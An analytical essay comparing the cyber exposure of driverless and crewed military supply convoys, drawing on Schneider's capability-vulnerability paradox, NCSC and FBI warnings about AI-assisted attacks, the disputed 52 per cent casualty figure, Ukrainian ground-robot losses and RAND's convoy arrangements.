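But drivers also cause many of the failures they are supposed to prevent. *Autonomous transportation* (Henry, 2018), an article in an Army logistics magazine, attributes as much as 90 per cent of vehicle accidents to driver error. Drivers also followed the wrong route into Nasiriyah in 2003. An enemy can bribe, threaten or capture a driver, and gains far more from capturing a soldier than from capturing a vehicle.

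The claim about the driver still holds for a truck that follows waypoints alone. It is weaker for a leader-follower convoy, which has a person in the lead vehicle, and for a cart that someone steers by video.

### Crewed trucks have networks too

Crewed trucks also rely on networked electronics. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) lists satellite positioning and "blue force trackers" among the systems that American forces increasingly depend on. A blue force tracker shows friendly vehicles on a shared map, and an intruder who altered the map could mislead a crew. Having a driver aboard does not guarantee protection against hijacking either. In 2015, researchers took over a Jeep while a journalist was driving it.

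| Opening for an enemy | Crewed truck | Same truck with a driving kit |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite position | Yes, though the driver may notice | Yes, unless the software notices |
| False map of friendly units | Misleads the crew | Misleads the staff who direct the truck |
| Engine and brake electronics | Yes | Yes |
| Computer that can steer | Usually absent from older trucks | Yes |
| Remote driver's link and workstation | No | Yes, if the army uses remote driving |
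| Pressure on the driver | Yes | Moves to the operator or planner |

The kit therefore adds to an existing attack surface. The additions are serious because an intruder who controls the steering and brakes can drive the truck away, whereas one who corrupts a crew's map still has to fool the crew.

### Losing many vehicles at once

A shared server can turn a small risk to each truck into a small risk of losing all of them. Crewed fleets have some of the same problem. Schneider describes how a US Navy red team got into the maintenance network for the crewed F-35 fighter without anyone noticing. An intruder there could ground a fleet that had no manual backup.

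Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that around 200 models of ground robot are in use in Ukraine. This variety limits the effect of a fault in any one model, but not the effect of a Starlink outage, since Starlink is the standard link for driving the robots remotely.

Variety also makes repairs harder. Kushniarou says that a unit with many suppliers faces "logistical hell" over spare parts, while a unit with only one or two can be crippled if a missile hits a factory or parts fail to arrive from China. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has limited itself to ten models and designed its own control board to fit all of them. This makes repairs easier, but it also means that very different robots share a part. Other armies will probably accept shared parts for the same reason, so the danger of losing many vehicles at once is likely to grow as these fleets mature.

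### Can an enemy reach the network?

Schneider quotes a Pentagon test report for fiscal 2014, which found it likely that determined attackers could gain "a foothold in most DoD networks". British and American warnings from late 2026 suggest that more attackers now have the necessary skill, because AI does much of the work:

- On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
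- Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, as covered in Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.
- On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).
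- On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that such campaigns had hit several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.)

The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). None of the four warnings mentions a military vehicle. The FBI directs its advice particularly at organisations with internet-facing applications, cloud services and systems shared with suppliers. A military radio network near the front is a different kind of target, but the companies that write a truck's software and the offices that plan its deliveries may well use such systems.

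AI-assisted attackers have also shown interest in physical machinery, not only in stealing data. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports an August advisory about the industrial controllers that run pumps and similar equipment, which differ from the computers in a truck. The agencies called the campaign "an active threat" and described attackers scouting for exposed controllers and developing tools.

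Some scholars doubt that breaking into networks achieves much in war. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that attacks over the internet are a poor substitute for physical force and matter mainly in combination with it. Gray's *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power* (2013) takes a similar view. This is a good objection to predictions that hackers will win wars on their own, but it is less reassuring for a convoy already within range of enemy drones. An intruder who halts 20 trucks for an hour may give the drones enough time to strike them.

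### Will defences close the gap?

Defenders have good tools. DARPA's rebuilt helicopter resisted a six-week attack, and AI is making the necessary proofs easier to produce. The NCSC says it has not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses, and that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The automated attacks are also "noisy" and so fairly easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

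It is less certain whether armies will use these defences in time. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. KBY Technologies also reports that the NCSC wants organisations to install security fixes within hours. That is awkward for an army that releases updates to its trucks in stages.

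Better defences would also protect crewed trucks, so they don't automatically narrow the difference in exposure between driverless and crewed convoys. The difference would shrink only if the army secured the parts that the driving kit adds. Because those parts are new, the army can write security requirements for them into the contract. Defences could therefore close the gap in principle, but no army has publicly shown that it has done so.

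### Schneider's capability-vulnerability paradox

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force officer, was a doctoral student when she set out a more general version of the worry in 2016. She argues that digital technology makes an army more effective and also more vulnerable, and that the combination can make war more likely. She sorts states by how much they rely on the technology:

- A digitally independent state hardly uses it. Its forces are less capable but offer few useful targets for a cyberattack.
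- A digitally enabled state fights better with it but can still fight without it.
- A digitally dependent state can no longer fight effectively without it.

Her main example is an air-defence missile whose makers replaced an analogue radar with a digital one. The advertised chance of a hit rose from 50 per cent to between 72 and 99 per cent. But the new radar connects to a network that an enemy can attack. It also needs less skill to operate, so its crews may lose the ability to notice a deception and override it.

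In a crisis, a weaker state knows that it will lose unless it cripples the stronger state's networks early. The stronger state knows this too and may strike first to protect them. Schneider compares this with the Japanese navy's dependence on oil before the Second World War. An American embargo threatened to immobilize the fleet and weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

How far the paradox applies to supply depends on what an army keeps in reserve. The US Army plans a first unit of 41 self-driving heavy trucks and has many ordinary ones, so it would be digitally enabled rather than dependent. Ukrainian units that supply contested cities mostly by robot are close to dependent on the robots there. Russia's loss of Starlink is the clearest case of dependence inviting an attack. It happened four years into the war, so it supports the idea that armies attack what their enemies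 depend on, but not that dependence starts wars.

Critics have questioned the link to war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities can raise or lower the risk of war depending on the political situation. One of its four mechanisms, "pressure release", works against escalation because a state that can retaliate through a network may feel less need to use missiles. An article in War on the Rocks argues that most cyber operations fall between "revolutionary" and "irrelevant", though the debate swings between those two labels. By its test, a revolutionary capability must do something new, or do something already possible far more cheaply or on a far larger scale. Jammers can already stop a convoy, but stopping every convoy in a country at once might qualify on scale.

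Schneider's later academic version, in a study of military revolutions, is more conditional. Its abstract says that instability comes from dependence combined with an enemy's ability to exploit the vulnerability, and that greater centralisation increases the danger. In 2016 she recommended keeping manual alternatives and practising with them. She conceded, as she also did in *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, that this takes money and training time. For a supply unit, following her recommendation would mean keeping some ordinary trucks and enough soldiers who still know how to drive them in a convoy.

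### Where the 52 per cent figure comes from

The main argument for driverless convoys is that they save lives. Supporters often say that 52 per cent of battlefield casualties occur while troops are delivering supplies, a figure Henry attributes to Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief. The percentage represents about 18,700 of roughly 36,000 American casualties over nine years in Iraq and Afghanistan.

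The figure is precise, but its origin is less certain. Physics Today's *Pentagon’s battlefield nuclear reactor plans come under fire* traces it to a 2015 RAND study. That appears to be *Integrating Operational Energy Implications into System-Level Combat Effects Modeling* (Daehner, Matsumura and colleagues, 2015), which simulated the fuel use and fighting power of an armoured brigade. It did not study casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the number probably came from an earlier source.

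The description has also changed as people repeated it. The 18,700 casualties came from hostile attacks during "land transport missions", which could include moving troops as well as supplies. Griffin's version is about supplies, and NDU Press (2024), a publisher at the Pentagon's National Defense University, narrows it further to deliveries of fuel and water. A separate count suggests that 18,700 is much too high for fuel and water deliveries alone. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Assessing Mobile Nuclear Reactor Usage in the Pacific* reports that at least 3,000 Army personnel and contractors were killed or wounded in attacks on fuel and water convoys from 2003 to 2007. That count covers fewer years, but they were among the worst of the Iraq war.

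The danger also fell while soldiers were still driving. Pentagon data show about five casualties per million gallons of fuel delivered in 2005 and almost none by 2013, according to Defense News' *Mobile nuclear reactors scathing report slams disturbing military program* (2021). The 2005 rate equals one casualty per 40 loads for a tanker that carries 5,000 gallons. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas credits the fall to better logistics in the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *Costly Army “Mobile Nuclear Reactors” Would Be Vulnerable to Precision Missile Strikes* (2021). He was campaigning against the Army's plan for mobile reactors, which it had justified partly by the danger to fuel convoys. The departure of American troops from Iraq by 2013 may also explain some of the fall. Even so, the data show that removing drivers is not the only way to protect them.

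The 52 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that supply runs were dangerous in two wars against insurgents with roadside bombs, but it doesn't show how many lives driverless trucks would save in the next war.

### Robots lost and lives saved in Ukraine

More recently, Ukraine's General Staff has credited ground robots with cutting personnel casualties by up to 30 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press. That is presumably the best case, and the report gives no method or baseline, so the figure is hard to check.

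The benefit could still be large. If each of the 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026 had replaced a trip by two soldiers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being killed or wounded, the robots would have prevented about 635 casualties that month. Both assumptions are invented, and the true number could be lower because commanders without robots would have ordered fewer trips.

Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot lasted an average of two sorties, so if the risk was constant, each trip had a roughly even chance of losing the robot. The Insider describes the purpose of such robots as "machines taking the hit instead of people". An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five because of drones and rough ground. But results vary considerably, and another unit used a single Termit for 18 sorties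 in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move.

When a robot doesn't arrive, whatever stopped it, the soldiers waiting for it miss a delivery, but that is much better than an ambush of the soldiers who would otherwise have carried the load. On the busiest sectors of the front, protecting those carriers usually takes priority, since a crewed truck could not get through anyway.

### What destroyed them

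The Insider names drones and mines as the main threats to Ukraine's ground robots. There is no publicly confirmed case of either side in the war losing a supply robot to a cyber intrusion. Jamming and the loss of Starlink have stopped robots or kept them from setting out, but neither requires anyone to break into a vehicle.

Counts of losses can't settle whether networked driverless convoys are more exposed than crewed ones. By 1 April 2026, analysts had found images of 278 knocked-out robots, 207 of them Ukrainian, but these losses are not a random sample. Much of the footage comes from drones, which film the robots they destroy, so a robot that an intruder quietly sent into a ditch would seldom appear. If investigators had established the cause of every loss and found no intrusion, a common statistical rule would put the true share of intrusions below about 3 ÷ 278, or 1.1 per cent, with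 95 per cent confidence, but only if the sample were random.

The sample is also small. Ukraine's ministry recorded 24,543 supply and evacuation missions in the first three months of 2026. If only one in 20 of those missions had lost its robot, Ukraine would have lost more than 1,200 robots, several times the number of Ukrainian losses that analysts had confirmed.

Intrusions could stay hidden for other reasons. A crew that loses contact with its robot may blame jamming and never learn the real cause. An army that discovers an intrusion has good reason not to tell the enemy that it worked, and an intruder who wants to reuse the method will also keep quiet. Even accidents can stay secret for months. The Starlink outage that left the US Navy's boats adrift became public only eight months later, in the account Marine Link carried.

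Still, the lack of public reports is some evidence that intrusion is rare. Iran displayed its captured American drone on television, and Ukrainian hackers publicised their trick with fake Starlink registrations. After hundreds of thousands of robot missions, a side that had taken over a whole supply fleet would probably have been tempted to publicise it too. Intrusion has therefore probably caused few losses so far compared with drones and mines. This evidence applies less to American trucks, which would share more software and have not yet faced an enemy.

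### One soldier in each truck

RAND's 2020 study looked for a compromise between crewed and driverless convoys. It compared three arrangements with current practice, in which two soldiers ride in each truck:

| Arrangement | Reduction in soldiers at risk | Soldiers still at risk, for every 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed lead truck, one soldier in each follower | 28% | 72 |
| Crewed lead truck, nobody in the followers | 37% | 63 |
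| Nobody in any truck | 78% | 22 |

The 22 soldiers left in the last row are presumably escorts. According to Henry, an Army convoy's escort team has four vehicles, each with a driver, a commander and a gunner.

RAND recommended starting with one soldier in each follower. This achieves about three-quarters of the reduction that empty followers would (28 ÷ 37) and keeps someone in every truck who can take over. According to McKay (2020), a summary of the study published under its lead author's name, the human operator provides the "redundancy and robustness" that the technology lacked. RAND treated the one-soldier arrangement as an interim step toward empty followers and urged the Army to address risks such as cyberattack early in development.

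Under this arrangement, the remaining soldiers have more to do and may be slow to react if the software suddenly requires them to intervene. RAND expected the Army to need fewer beginner drivers and more senior ones. The soldier in the cab is also still in danger, which would be hard to justify on a route where half the vehicles don't come back.

The Army did not visibly follow this path. A review of the study, published the same year under the same title, *Automating Army Convoys*, noted that the Army had yet to commit fully to the technology after 15 years of work. The Georgetown Security Studies Review later repeated RAND's recommendation, but in 2023 the Army began returning its leader-follower trucks to the fleet without their kits. *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*, a parts supplier's article in OEM Off-Highway, says that recent Army efforts again favour a crewed lead vehicle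 with automated followers.

None of the three modes listed in the contract notice for the new heavy truck puts a soldier in each follower truck. The closest current equivalent is the safety drivers in the Fort Benning trials. Ukraine skipped this intermediate stage because its crews could not survive on the road, and moved the driver to a shelter instead.
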